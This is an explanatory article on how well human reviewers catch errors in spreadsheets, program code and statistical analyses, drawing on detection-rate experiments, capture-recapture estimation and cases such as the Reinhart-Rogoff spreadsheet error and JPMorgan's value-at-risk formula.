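# How often reviewers catch errors in data analyses and statistics, and whether AI-written work is reviewed any differently

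## What a detection rate is and how it is measured

Most data analyses that people rely on go through some kind of review. A colleague reads the spreadsheet before the budget goes out, a second programmer checks the code behind a clinical trial, referees read the manuscript, and auditors test the company's accounts. Reviewers in all of these settings miss errors, and researchers have been measuring how many for about half a century. Language models now write some of these analyses, so the person approving one may be doing the same task with a new kind of author. In every case, the practical question is how likely an analysis is to be wrong after someone has checked and passed it.

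The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present in a piece of work that a reviewer finds. A *surviving error* is an error that remains after the review. A *false alarm* is a reviewer's report of an error where there is none. *Error prevalence* is the share of analyses that contain at least one error before review. *Planted errors* are errors that researchers insert on purpose so that they know exactly how many a reviewer could have found. Software engineers often call the detection rate of a whole inspection its "effectiveness". El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite an average effectiveness of 57% from the literature for inspections of code and design documents.

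### From detection to the errors that remain

Suppose 1,000 analyses come in for review and 300 of them are faulty. The reviewer rejects 60% of the faulty ones, which leaves 120 that pass. The reviewer also raises false alarms, and because of them rejects 10% of the 700 sound analyses, so 630 sound ones pass. Of the 750 analyses that get through, 120 are wrong, or 16%. In general, with p for prevalence, d for the chance that the reviewer rejects a faulty analysis and f for the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound one, the share of passed analyses that are still wrong is

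p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If prevalence doubles to 60% and the reviewer is equally good, the share of passed work that contains errors rises from 16% to 40%. A detection rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust checked work. The table shows the formula's results for three levels of prevalence and three of d, with f held at 0.1.

| Prevalence before review | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
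|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 14% |
| 94% | 92% | 87% | 64% |

The bottom row is plausible. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pools intensive audits of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using, and the auditors found errors in 94% of them. The middle column is close to the paper's average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments.

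A detection rate can't always be used as d in the formula, because it measures how often reviewers catch single errors and d applies to a whole analysis. The two are equal when each faulty analysis contains one error and the reviewer rejects any analysis in which they find an error. If an analysis contains five errors, and the reviewer has an independent 60% chance of finding each, the reviewer will find at least one of them 99% of the time and all five only 8% of the time. A reviewer who rejects an analysis after finding any error would therefore stop nearly all such analyses on the first pass, but one who corrects the errors they find and then approves the analysis would leave at least one error in 92% of them.

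### Errors and defensible choices

Measuring a detection rate assumes that people agree on what an error is. Often they do, because the error is plain once a reviewer points it out. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, a review of 884 retraction notices, quotes one notice stating that some positive results had been entered as negative. *Statistical heartburn*, a re-analysis of four articles from one food-research laboratory, lists impossible sample sizes and averages. If ten people each answer in whole numbers, for instance, their average cannot be 3.45.

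A defensible choice is not an error. One analyst may drop extreme values while another keeps them, or one may adjust for income while another sees a good reason not to. Their results differ although neither has made a mistake, so disagreement between teams that analyse the same data is not an error rate. A workable definition is that an error conflicts with the data, with arithmetic, with the method the analyst claims to have used, or with a rule that competent analysts share. A reviewer can demonstrate such a conflict but can only argue against a defensible choice.

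It is sometimes unclear whether an analysis contains an error. *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses* examines 145 research products that draw on survey data, and counts any failure to use a correct approach for the survey's sample design as an analytic error. One example is ignoring the weights that correct for some people's greater chance of selection. An analyst who never noticed the weights made an error. If she left them out on purpose and says why, other statisticians may still object, but it is less clear that she made an error, even though the published numbers could be the same in both cases.

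Measuring detection is also difficult because some errors are hard to prove even after someone has detected them. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, calls these Cassandra errors and contrasts them with Eureka errors, which are easy to prove. He sets apart what he calls puffery, the practice of picking questionable assumptions because they strengthen a case. A reviewer can notice a Cassandra error or puffery and raise it but fail to get it changed. Whether that counts as a detection depends on whether the researcher scores what reviewers notice or what they get changed.

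### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. If an experimenter inserts ten and the reviewer finds six, the rate is 60%. The method can also estimate how many natural errors the work contains. If the same reviewer also finds 12 natural errors, and found both kinds at the same rate, the work contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 natural errors, of which about eight remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of this idea in software to Mills in 1972.

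They also report the standard objection, which Musa and co-authors raised in 1984, that it is difficult to invent errors that resemble natural ones and that invented errors are much easier to find. If so, planted errors give a detection rate that is too high and an estimate of remaining errors that is too low. Two tests of spreadsheet-checking software that Panko describes give the objection some support, though not much. In the first, the programs caught 27% of planted errors. In the second, testers with such software found a far smaller share of the errors that real developers had made. But the second test did not use all of the software's functions, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

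The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because the experimenter decides which errors to plant. In his 2008 paper, Panko gives what he calls rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the model's design, such as leaving out something the calculation needs. Even so, an experimenter who plants ten slips and one who plants ten design errors could reach opposite conclusions about the same reviewer. A detection rate depends on the errors used to measure it, so it is risky to compare two studies' rates without also comparing their errors.

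One compromise is to plant errors that somebody really made. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues re-used, researchers collected the errors people had made in writing requirements documents (specifications of what a piece of software must do), then put them back before new inspectors read the text. This deals with most of Musa's objection, but it leaves out errors that nobody ever noticed, which are presumably the hardest to find.

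### Re-checking work that has already passed

Researchers can instead recheck published or approved work. The errors in it are natural, and the first reviewers did not know they would be tested. *Statistical heartburn* found about 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities in four articles this way, even after allowing generously for rounding and giving the original authors the benefit of the doubt.

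A re-check of published articles counts only the surviving errors that the second checker finds, and second checkers miss errors too. If a re-check finds errors in 20% of articles, and the checkers would recognise 60% of the faulty ones, then the true share of faulty articles is about 33%, provided the checkers raised no false alarms. A strict checker who scores defensible choices as errors inflates the count. The re-check also can't establish the first reviewer's detection rate, because the errors that reviewer caught disappeared before publication and usually left no record.

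Panko makes a related complaint about the audits of working spreadsheets. The auditors reported only the errors they found, and none of the audits had several inspectors check the same spreadsheet separately, which would have allowed an estimate of how many errors were missed. His 94% figure is therefore a minimum for the audited spreadsheets. It may still be too high for spreadsheets in general, because most of the audits came from commercial firms, whose clients may have had reasons to worry.

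How a re-check selects its material affects how widely its findings apply. The survey study drew its 145 products as a formal stratified sample, so its findings can be generalised to a wider literature, whereas findings from four articles from one laboratory cannot. Retraction notices are more selective still, because they include an error only if somebody noticed it and a journal acted. The review of 884 notices found that 28% described problems in preparing or analysing data, but that is a share of retractions, not of all published analyses.

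### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A single reviewer's error count is not enough to determine their detection rate. If a reviewer reports six errors, the work may have held ten, for a detection rate of 60%, or 30, for a rate of 20%. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) show in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that no amount of inspection by one person can separate the average number of defects from the detection rate, because the counts depend only on the product of the two.

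A second reviewer who works independently can separate them. The mathematician George Pólya gave the best-known version: Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, imagines two people who read the same proofs. Let the text hold m errors, and let reader A find a of them, reader B find b, and both find c. If B's finds are a fair sample of all the errors, then A's success on that sample, c/b, should be close to A's success on the whole text, a/m. Setting the two equal gives

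m ≈ ab/c

and the number that neither reader found is about (a − c)(b − c)/c. Suppose A finds 10 errors, B finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14 different errors, so about 6 remain. The detection rates come out as well: 4 of B's 8 for A, or 50%, and 4 of A's 10 for B, or 40%.

The formula is older than Pólya's note. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial that credits it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekar and mentions its use by demographers. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count animals that they catch, mark and release, so the method is called "capture-recapture". It gives no estimate when the readers find no errors in common, and an unreliable one when they have few in common. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate approaches the true number as the number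 of errors grows, provided the readers work independently and each is equally likely to find any error. The proof guarantees little for texts of ordinary size. For two readers who each find half the errors, it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true number, 95% of the time, only when the text has roughly 34,000 errors. Actual accuracy is better, but the estimate of 20 for the two readers in the earlier example still has a standard deviation of about 5.5.

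A worse problem is that errors differ in difficulty. Suppose an analysis has ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and two readers each find an easy error 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On average each reader finds ten errors, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. About eight errors remain, nearly all of them hard, but the readers would conclude that almost none do, because they have found nearly 12 different errors between them.

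Briand and colleagues found this underestimate with real inspectors when they applied several estimators to inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre, on documents with 15 to 29 known errors. The plain overlap estimate fell a median 45% short of the true number with two inspectors and 34% short with three. An estimate 45% too low makes a team that found 40% of the errors look as if it had found 73%. They judged none of the methods accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and for four or more they recommended an estimator that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. The overlap estimate does not always fall short. Inspectors who specialise in different kinds of error share fewer finds, which raises the estimate. False alarms also raise it if nobody removes them, because they lengthen each inspector's list and seldom appear on more than one.

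A poor estimate of the total number of errors may still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an organisation that wants its inspections to find at least 57% of errors. The inspectors find 20 of 30, but an estimate that is 20% too low gives a total of 24. The estimated detection rate is therefore 83% instead of 67%, and the document passes, as it should. If the inspectors had found only 15 of the 30, the same estimate would have given a rate of 63%, and the document would have passed even though it needed another inspection.

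### Adding reviewers

If one reviewer finds a share d of the errors, then k reviewers who work independently should together find

1 − (1 − d)^k

since an error survives only when all k of them miss it. At d = 0.6 that makes 84% for two reviewers and 94% for three. The formula is behind a good deal of optimism about second and third checks, and it needs the same assumption as the overlap estimate: that an error one reviewer has missed is no harder than average for the next.

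With the 20 easy and hard errors, each reader's rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% for two readers and 88% for three. The actual figures are 59% and 64%, because the first reader finds most of the easy errors and the others mainly find the same ones again. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed that in general, whenever errors vary in difficulty, a calculation from the average detection rate understates how many will remain after repeated readings. For example, anyone notices "hte", while a wrong cross-reference between equations is much easier to miss. He suggested sorting errors into groups of similar difficulty and keeping a separate tally for each. Few review processes keep even one tally, so the formula is best treated as an upper limit for reviewers who look for the same things. In the spreadsheet experiment that Panko cites, people working alone found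 63% of the errors. The formula predicts 95% for three people, but teams of three found 83%.

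## Inspecting spreadsheets and program code for planted errors

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports the experiment in which teams of three found 83% of the errors, rather than the 95% the formula predicts. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates in management information systems to find them. He took his procedure from code inspection, a software engineering method that Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. Each inspector reads every line of a program alone, and the inspectors then meet to agree on a list of errors. Panko's students inspected the spreadsheet alone, then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again.

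Working alone, the students found 63% of the eight errors, while the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all of its members had missed alone, and one group failed to report an error that a member had already found. The whole gain came from pooling the three members' lists, which doesn't require a meeting, and Panko questioned whether the meeting was necessary.

The inspectors worked under good conditions. The spreadsheet had only about 20 unique formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on checking the spreadsheets behind company accounts. The students spent about 45 minutes on it, more than two minutes per formula, and Panko did not let them leave early. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) adds a result that the original paper left out. Students in another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, stopped after 32 minutes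 on average and found 52% of the errors. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the extra 13 minutes raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points. Reviewers at work usually stop when they feel finished, so 52% may be the more realistic figure.

In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Panko reports detection rates near 90% only for typing slips and wrong cell references in short formulas. Rates were far lower for the same slips in long formulas, for faulty logic, and for omissions of something the spreadsheet should contain. Pooling inspectors' lists helped most with these harder errors, as one would expect. If 90% of inspectors find an error, two more inspectors can add at most ten percentage points to the detection rate, but an error that 30% find has a 66% chance of appearing on at least one of three lists.

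The students were also overconfident about their solo inspections. Panko's 2000 paper reports a related experiment in which people built spreadsheets and then estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class that 14% of the spreadsheets were correct and asked who thought theirs was among them, well over half raised their hands. These people were judging their own work, not inspecting someone else's, but a similar explanation may apply to both. Panko argues in his 2016 review that people notice the errors they fix but don't know how many remain.

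### Why three reviewers found less than the formula predicts

The independence formula predicts that a group of three would miss 5% of the errors, but the groups missed 17%. The error that one group lost accounts for only 0.6 of a percentage point of this gap, because 20 groups with eight errors each had 160 chances to report one. Differences in skill between students can't explain the gap either, provided that the groups formed without regard to skill. When every error is equally hard, the chance that three randomly chosen people all miss one depends only on the average miss rate.

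Differences in how hard the errors are to find can explain this. Suppose an inspector has a 95% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 31% chance of finding each one in the harder half. The average is 63%, as in the experiment. Three inspectors together would find almost all of the easier errors and 1 − 0.69³, or 67%, of the harder ones. That is about 84% overall, close to the 83% that Panko observed.

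This split is only an example, and others also fit the results. If two of the eight errors have a detection rate of 15% and six have a rate of 79%, one inspector still finds 63% on average and three find 84%. But six inspectors would find 95% of the errors under the first split and 91% under the second, while the independence formula gives 99.7%. The results for one and three inspectors therefore don't show how much a fourth or fifth would add.

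A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a payroll and expenses workbook and asked people to correct what they found. Their 34 accounting and finance students, working alone, corrected 58%. The researchers then merged the corrections of every possible group of three students. The average trio had corrected 81%, compared with the 93% expected if each student independently had a 58% chance of correcting each error. The students never met, so the shortfall can't be due to errors lost in meetings. The average over all possible trios depends only on how many students corrected each error, so the shortfall must come from some errors being harder than others.

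How hard an error was to correct depended partly on its category. Students corrected 11% of the clerical errors, such as misspellings, and 63% to 65% of the errors in each of the other three categories. If all the errors within a category had been equally hard, trios would have corrected 89% of the errors overall, so most of the shortfall came from differences within categories. For example, 58% of the students corrected a formula that compared spending with a limit of 7,000 instead of 70,000, but only 12% corrected a formula that drew the wrong figure from another worksheet.

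### Whether professionals do better

Most of the inspectors in these experiments were students, so their results may not apply to experienced staff. Bishop and McDaid also tested 13 people who used spreadsheets in industry, eight of them accountants. The industry group corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, compared with 58% in 36 minutes for the students. The table shows the results by type of error.

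| Type of planted error | Number | Professionals corrected | Students corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |

Thirteen professionals are too few to estimate the size of their advantage precisely. They also received the task by email and had no time limit, while the students did it in class. The professionals did worse than the students on the formula with the spending limit, which 38% of the professionals corrected. Nearly all of them checked that cell exactly twice, and the researchers suggest that they understood its logic easily and so did not look closely enough at the number.

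These figures are correction rates, and some of the professionals detected an error but failed to fix it. Of the 13, 38% corrected the formula that drew on another worksheet, while another 46% noticed that it was wrong but their replacement was also wrong. The original formula contained two mistakes, and most of those who failed had fixed only one. A reviewer's report can be too favourable in such cases, because it lists the error as found even though the total is still wrong.

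Instructions also seem to matter. Howe and Simkin had earlier given 228 students an almost identical workbook and told them that it might contain spelling errors. Those students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants had no such warning, and most of the professionals considered clerical errors irrelevant. Excluding clerical errors, the detection rate in Bishop and McDaid's study rises to 77% for professionals and 63% for students.

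Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for expertise, or none. In 1993, Galletta and co-workers tested 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students, who found 56% of the planted errors on average. Panko reports that the accountants did slightly better than the students, and that experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. Bishop and McDaid point out that the study relied on participants' own ratings of their spreadsheet expertise, which may have hidden a difference. Panko's 2016 review describes a harder test that Anderson gave to experienced developers in 2004. Of its 14 errors, three had detection rates below 10% and half were below 40%. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

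Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, tested whether changing how a spreadsheet is presented helps reviewers find errors. They planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and gave it to 113 MBA students in five formats. The students found about 50% of the errors overall. Those who worked on paper found more than those who worked on a screen, but they took longer, which may partly explain their advantage. Students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers. A special printout with each formula in small type under its result did not raise the detection rate either, though it appeared to reduce false alarms.

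*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites an average detection rate of 63% across eight such laboratory experiments with 982 participants, close to the 60% across nine experiments in Panko's 2016 review. Aurigemma and Panko also ran an experiment with errors that people had made naturally while building a simple spreadsheet model. The human inspectors performed about as well as in the earlier studies, which is some evidence that planted errors are not much easier to find. But if a spreadsheet's errors are mostly omissions, a reviewer should expect to find much less than 60% of them.

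### Program code

Panko's estimates of the share of errors people catch when they inspect program code have fallen over time. In *Hitting the Wall* (1996) he wrote that people catch only about half. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) he put the usual result for one inspector at 40% or less, and in 2016 at 20% to 40%. The summaries cite several of the same experiments, by Myers, Selby and others, so the lower figures are not evidence that programmers became worse at inspection. "About half" is probably too high for a programmer who inspects code alone.

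Detection rates in Johnson and Tjahjono's 1997 experiment were at the low end. According to Panko's 2007 paper, individuals found 23% of the planted errors, teams of three found 44% on average, and the best team found 63%. Here too, teams of three found fewer errors on average than they would have if each member's chance of catching an error were independent of the others'.

| Experiment | One reviewer | Three reviewers, predicted | Three reviewers, observed |
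|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet, students combined on paper | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 54% | 44% |

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested the effect of team size on a working software project rather than in a laboratory. The experiment ran for 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Each time a piece of code was ready, the researchers randomly assigned it one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. With two teams, they also varied whether the code's author fixed the defects the first team found before the second team began. The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, who carried out 88 inspections.

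Inspections with two reviewers found more defects than those with one, but using four reviewers instead of two did not increase the number found. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams did no better than using one team, and repairing defects between the two teams' inspections brought no reliable gain. Total working hours increased with the number of reviewers.

Surprisingly, teams of four reviewers found no more defects than teams of two. When preparing alone, members of the larger teams each found about as many defects as members of the smaller teams, and their finds did not overlap more, so together they should have found more. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost some true defects at their meetings, where they threw out a greater share of what members had reported. The result could also be due to chance, since only 13 inspections used a single team of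 four and teams received varying amounts of faulty code.

Because nobody had planted these defects, the researchers could not calculate detection rates. Instead, they compared defects found per thousand lines, assuming that all the code was about equally faulty. They also tried the overlap estimate, but a typical 300-line unit yielded only about four true defects, and reviewers often found none of the same ones.

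Porter and colleagues also disagree with Panko about meetings. At Lucent, 30% of defects were first found at the meeting, compared with none in Panko's groups. Other industrial studies cited by Porter and colleagues report 25% and 5%. At the Lucent meetings, one reviewer talked the others through the code a few lines at a time, which may have helped them notice new defects. Panko's students had already spent 45 minutes on 20 formulas and may have found all the errors they could. Meetings may therefore add more when reviewers have rushed their individual preparation.

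Of the issues recorded in review meetings at Lucent, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. A long list of review comments is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found many errors.

### Spreadsheets already in use

Laboratory spreadsheets are small and tidy, so researchers have also inspected spreadsheets that organisations rely on. In these field audits, nobody knows how many errors exist or where they are, and the auditor often can't ask the developer what a formula was supposed to do. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, trained business and engineering students and recent graduates to examine 50 such workbooks with two software tools and then check the remaining formulas. The median workbook had between 105 and 193 unique formulas, depending on the tool that counted them. The audits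 took 3.25 hours on average, whereas inspecting the median workbook at the pace of Panko's students would take roughly four to seven hours.

The auditors found 483 errors, spread across 47 of the 50 workbooks. Their detection rate is unknown because the total number of errors is unknown. They could have caught 60% of about 805 errors or 30% of 1,610. Powell and colleagues say their procedure could not guarantee finding every error. This also makes it hard to judge how well their software performed. One tool flagged 36% of the cells that the audit had identified as wrong, but its real detection rate could be lower because that figure leaves out errors that both the tool and the auditors missed. About 90% of the tool's flags were false alarms.

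The share of spreadsheets with errors also depends on what the auditors count. Panko's 2000 paper lists seven field audits that together found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but the audits from 1997 onwards found them in 91% of 54. This doesn't necessarily mean that spreadsheets got worse. The largest early audit covered 273 spreadsheets and reported only errors big enough to require additional tax payments, and Panko thinks most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch more than half of the errors. Powell and colleagues, by contrast, counted any formula with a number typed into it as an error. Such formulas make up 38% of their 483 errors. They can cause trouble when someone changes an assumption, but their current results may be correct.

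### How many errors remain after a check

The share of spreadsheets still wrong after a check depends partly on how often people make errors. Researchers measure this with the *cell error rate*, the share of cells that contain an error. Panko's 2016 review gives an average of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Powell and colleagues found errors in 1.8% of formula cells in working spreadsheets, but they counted a wrong formula copied into ten cells ten times.

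If a result depends on n cells and each has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)^n

In *Hitting the Wall*, 72 students built a model for pricing a wall. The standard solution had 25 cells, and the students made errors in 1.7% of cells. If errors are independent, that rate implies that 35% of the models would be wrong, and 38% were. By the same calculation, a 1% error rate gives a 10% chance of at least one error in ten cells and an 18% chance in twenty, but the paper states that an error is almost certain over ten or twenty cells, a mistake that was left uncorrected.

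The table combines the 3.9% rate with two of the detection rates from the experiments, 60% for one reviewer and 83% for three. It assumes that someone correctly fixes every error the reviewers find and that nobody adds new ones.

| Formulas behind the result | Wrong before review | Wrong after one reviewer | Wrong after three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 63% | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 79% | 49% |

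Real spreadsheets may begin with fewer errors than laboratory ones, which would make these percentages too high. The detection rates may also be too high, because many of the errors people make are hard to find. In the wall experiment, 17 of the 30 errors were omissions, most often forgetting that each crew had two workers. After a 20-minute lesson on finding errors, 19 students with faulty models tried to correct them, and only three (16%) succeeded. The students were checking their own work, and Panko suggests that the thinking behind a mistake can also keep its author from seeing it.

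## Spreadsheet errors that survived review in economics, finance and public health

The inspectors in the experiments had the formulas and time to read them, but people who approve an analysis at work often see only its results. Serious errors can go unnoticed when nobody independent checks the calculations in a spreadsheet, as three well-known failures show. They occurred in a paper on government debt, a bank's risk model and England's count of Covid-19 cases.

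### The average that left out five countries

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented "Growth in a Time of Debt" at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, according to the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*. They took data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of government debt to gross domestic product (GDP). Economic growth averaged 4.1% a year in the group with the least debt, 2.8% in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) point out in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on the effects of high debt that Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, cited in his plan for the US budget.

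The paper had little formal checking before it came out. It appeared in the association's conference proceedings, and Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, writes that such notes then had, in effect, the status of working papers, so authors did not have to post their data. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well ordinary journal referees perform. But the error also remained despite a large expert readership. By April 2013, Google Scholar had more than 500 entries citing or listing the paper. The association now requires data and code for proceedings papers too, but the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026) describes the check on them as more limited than the one for peer-reviewed papers.

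Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, found the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet error while working on a term paper for an econometrics class. A Reuters report quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) says that he expected to reproduce the results and then challenge the idea that debt had caused the slow growth. He could not reproduce them. Robert Pollin, a professor who later became his co-author, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong.

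Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but the files did not show which series, years and methods the paper used. Herndon and his co-authors used the public data to calculate figures close to those they later published as correct. These figures did not match the paper's, so they knew something was wrong, but not where. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique came out 11 days later.

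The formula averaged rows 30 to 44 of a table that ran to row 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, as did the formulas for a longer sample that began in 1790. Only Belgium's absence affected the −0.1% average. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP, and the authors had separately excluded the years in which Australia and Canada did. Belgium had 25 years above that level, and its growth in those years averaged 2.6%.

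The paper gave the number of country-years in the top group as 96, but the spreadsheet formula used 71. Readers could see the discrepancy only by opening the spreadsheet and clicking on the cell. Panko's inspectors caught most errors of this kind, so anyone who had the file could probably have found this one easily.

The economist Dean Baker had asked for the data much earlier. In a 2015 addendum, Rogoff says that Baker emailed Reinhart in 2010 and that she did not reply because she and her husband found his tone insulting. Rogoff adds that he and Reinhart posted their data within a reasonable time and did more than the proceedings required. It is impossible to know whether Baker would have found the error.

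### How much the slip accounts for

The critics' figure for growth above 90% debt is 2.2%. The range error explains only part of the gap between that and −0.1%. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They averaged each country's years in the group before averaging the countries, so New Zealand's single remaining year counted as much as Britain's 19. The critics gave each country-year equal weight instead.

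The two choices interact in New Zealand's data. Its growth in the four excluded years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. In 1951, the only year left, growth was −7.6%, which somebody copied to the summary sheet as −7.9%. The seven country averages behind the published figure were 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% each for Ireland and the United Kingdom, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −2.0% for the United States and −7.9% for New Zealand. Their mean is −0.1%, but it would be 1.4% if New Zealand were entered at 2.6%, its average over all five years.

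In the journal version of their critique, Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with every combination of the three departures from their own method.

| Departures from the critics' method | Average growth, debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Range slip | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country | 1.9% |
| Range slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range slip and equal weights | 1.4% |
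| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The spreadsheet range error, the exclusions and the equal weighting each lower the average by 0.3 percentage points alone, but together they lower it by 2.2. The range error lowers it by 0.2 points when added to the exclusions alone and by 0.5 when added to the equal weighting alone. When each effect is averaged over every order in which the three could be added, the weighting accounts for about 1.0 points of the gap, the exclusions for about 0.9 and the range error for about 0.3, or roughly a seventh.

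### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range slip on the night they received the critique. In their fuller reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they "adamantly" denied the other two charges. Rogoff later argued that equal weighting is normal in international finance, because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating and because successive years in the same country are not independent evidence. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in another, but object that Reinhart and Rogoff never mentioned or justified the choice in the paper. That is a fair criticism of the reporting, but the weighting itself is defensible. The range slip is clearly an error, since Reinhart and Rogoff claimed to cover 20 countries and their formula covered 15.

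The exclusion of New Zealand's data is harder to classify. The critics called it selective, noting that Reinhart and Rogoff had kept the same years for the United States, whose economy was mostly shrinking. Reinhart and Rogoff answered that archival work involves constant judgements about unreliable data, and that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when it had low debt and fast growth, although including it would have strengthened their result. But when they restored New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 in *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), they described the change as a coding correction.

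The same document gives the average after each change the authors made. Cleaning up the sheet moved it from the published −0.1% to 0.0%, and correcting the range raised it to 0.3%. Restoring the two New Zealand years raised it to 1.0%. They then tried a different source for New Zealand's growth, which recorded a boom in 1951 where the original recorded a slump, and the average rose to 2.0%. This is close to the critics' 2.2%, even though it keeps the equal weights. The authors wrote that it was not obvious which source had the dates right. Even a perfect check of the formulas could not have settled that question.

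Their main defence was that they had always stressed the medians, which extreme values affect less. In the original paper, median growth was 2.9% with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 1.6% with debt above that. But the range error had affected the medians too. Correcting it raised the median for the high-debt group to 1.9%, which is 1.0 points below the other group and about the difference they had been telling the public. Also using the new source for New Zealand raised it to 2.5%, which reduced the difference to 0.4 points.

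Rogoff is right that the slip by itself had a minor effect on the numbers, but the published average did not hold up after the authors' own corrections. Herndon and colleagues concluded that governments could no longer defend austerity by claiming that debt above 90% of GDP consistently produces a sharp fall in growth. Rogoff replied that he and Reinhart had never claimed a sudden drop at 90%, and that later studies still found slower growth at high debt.

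The critique also contained mistakes. A table note in the Herndon and colleagues working paper lists the countries that the spreadsheet range error left out, but omits Belgium, the only one whose absence changed the headline figure. Another sentence gave the growth rates of the least indebted countries as those of the most indebted, and Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) carries the correction. The three economists missed these mistakes even though they were writing about somebody else's careless errors and must have expected hostile readers.

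### A risk model that divided by the wrong number

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. Its chief investment office held the position and monitored the risk using value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes that the bank changed its model for this measure during the period of the losses. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own review found a formula error in a spreadsheet used to calculate value at risk, and that the error lowered the result.

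The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, but the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been. If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the correct result is 9.5%, but the formula gives 4.8%. Understating rate changes makes a portfolio look less volatile and so lowers its value at risk. A reviewer who saw only the output would have had little reason to object, because 4.8% is as plausible as 9.5%.

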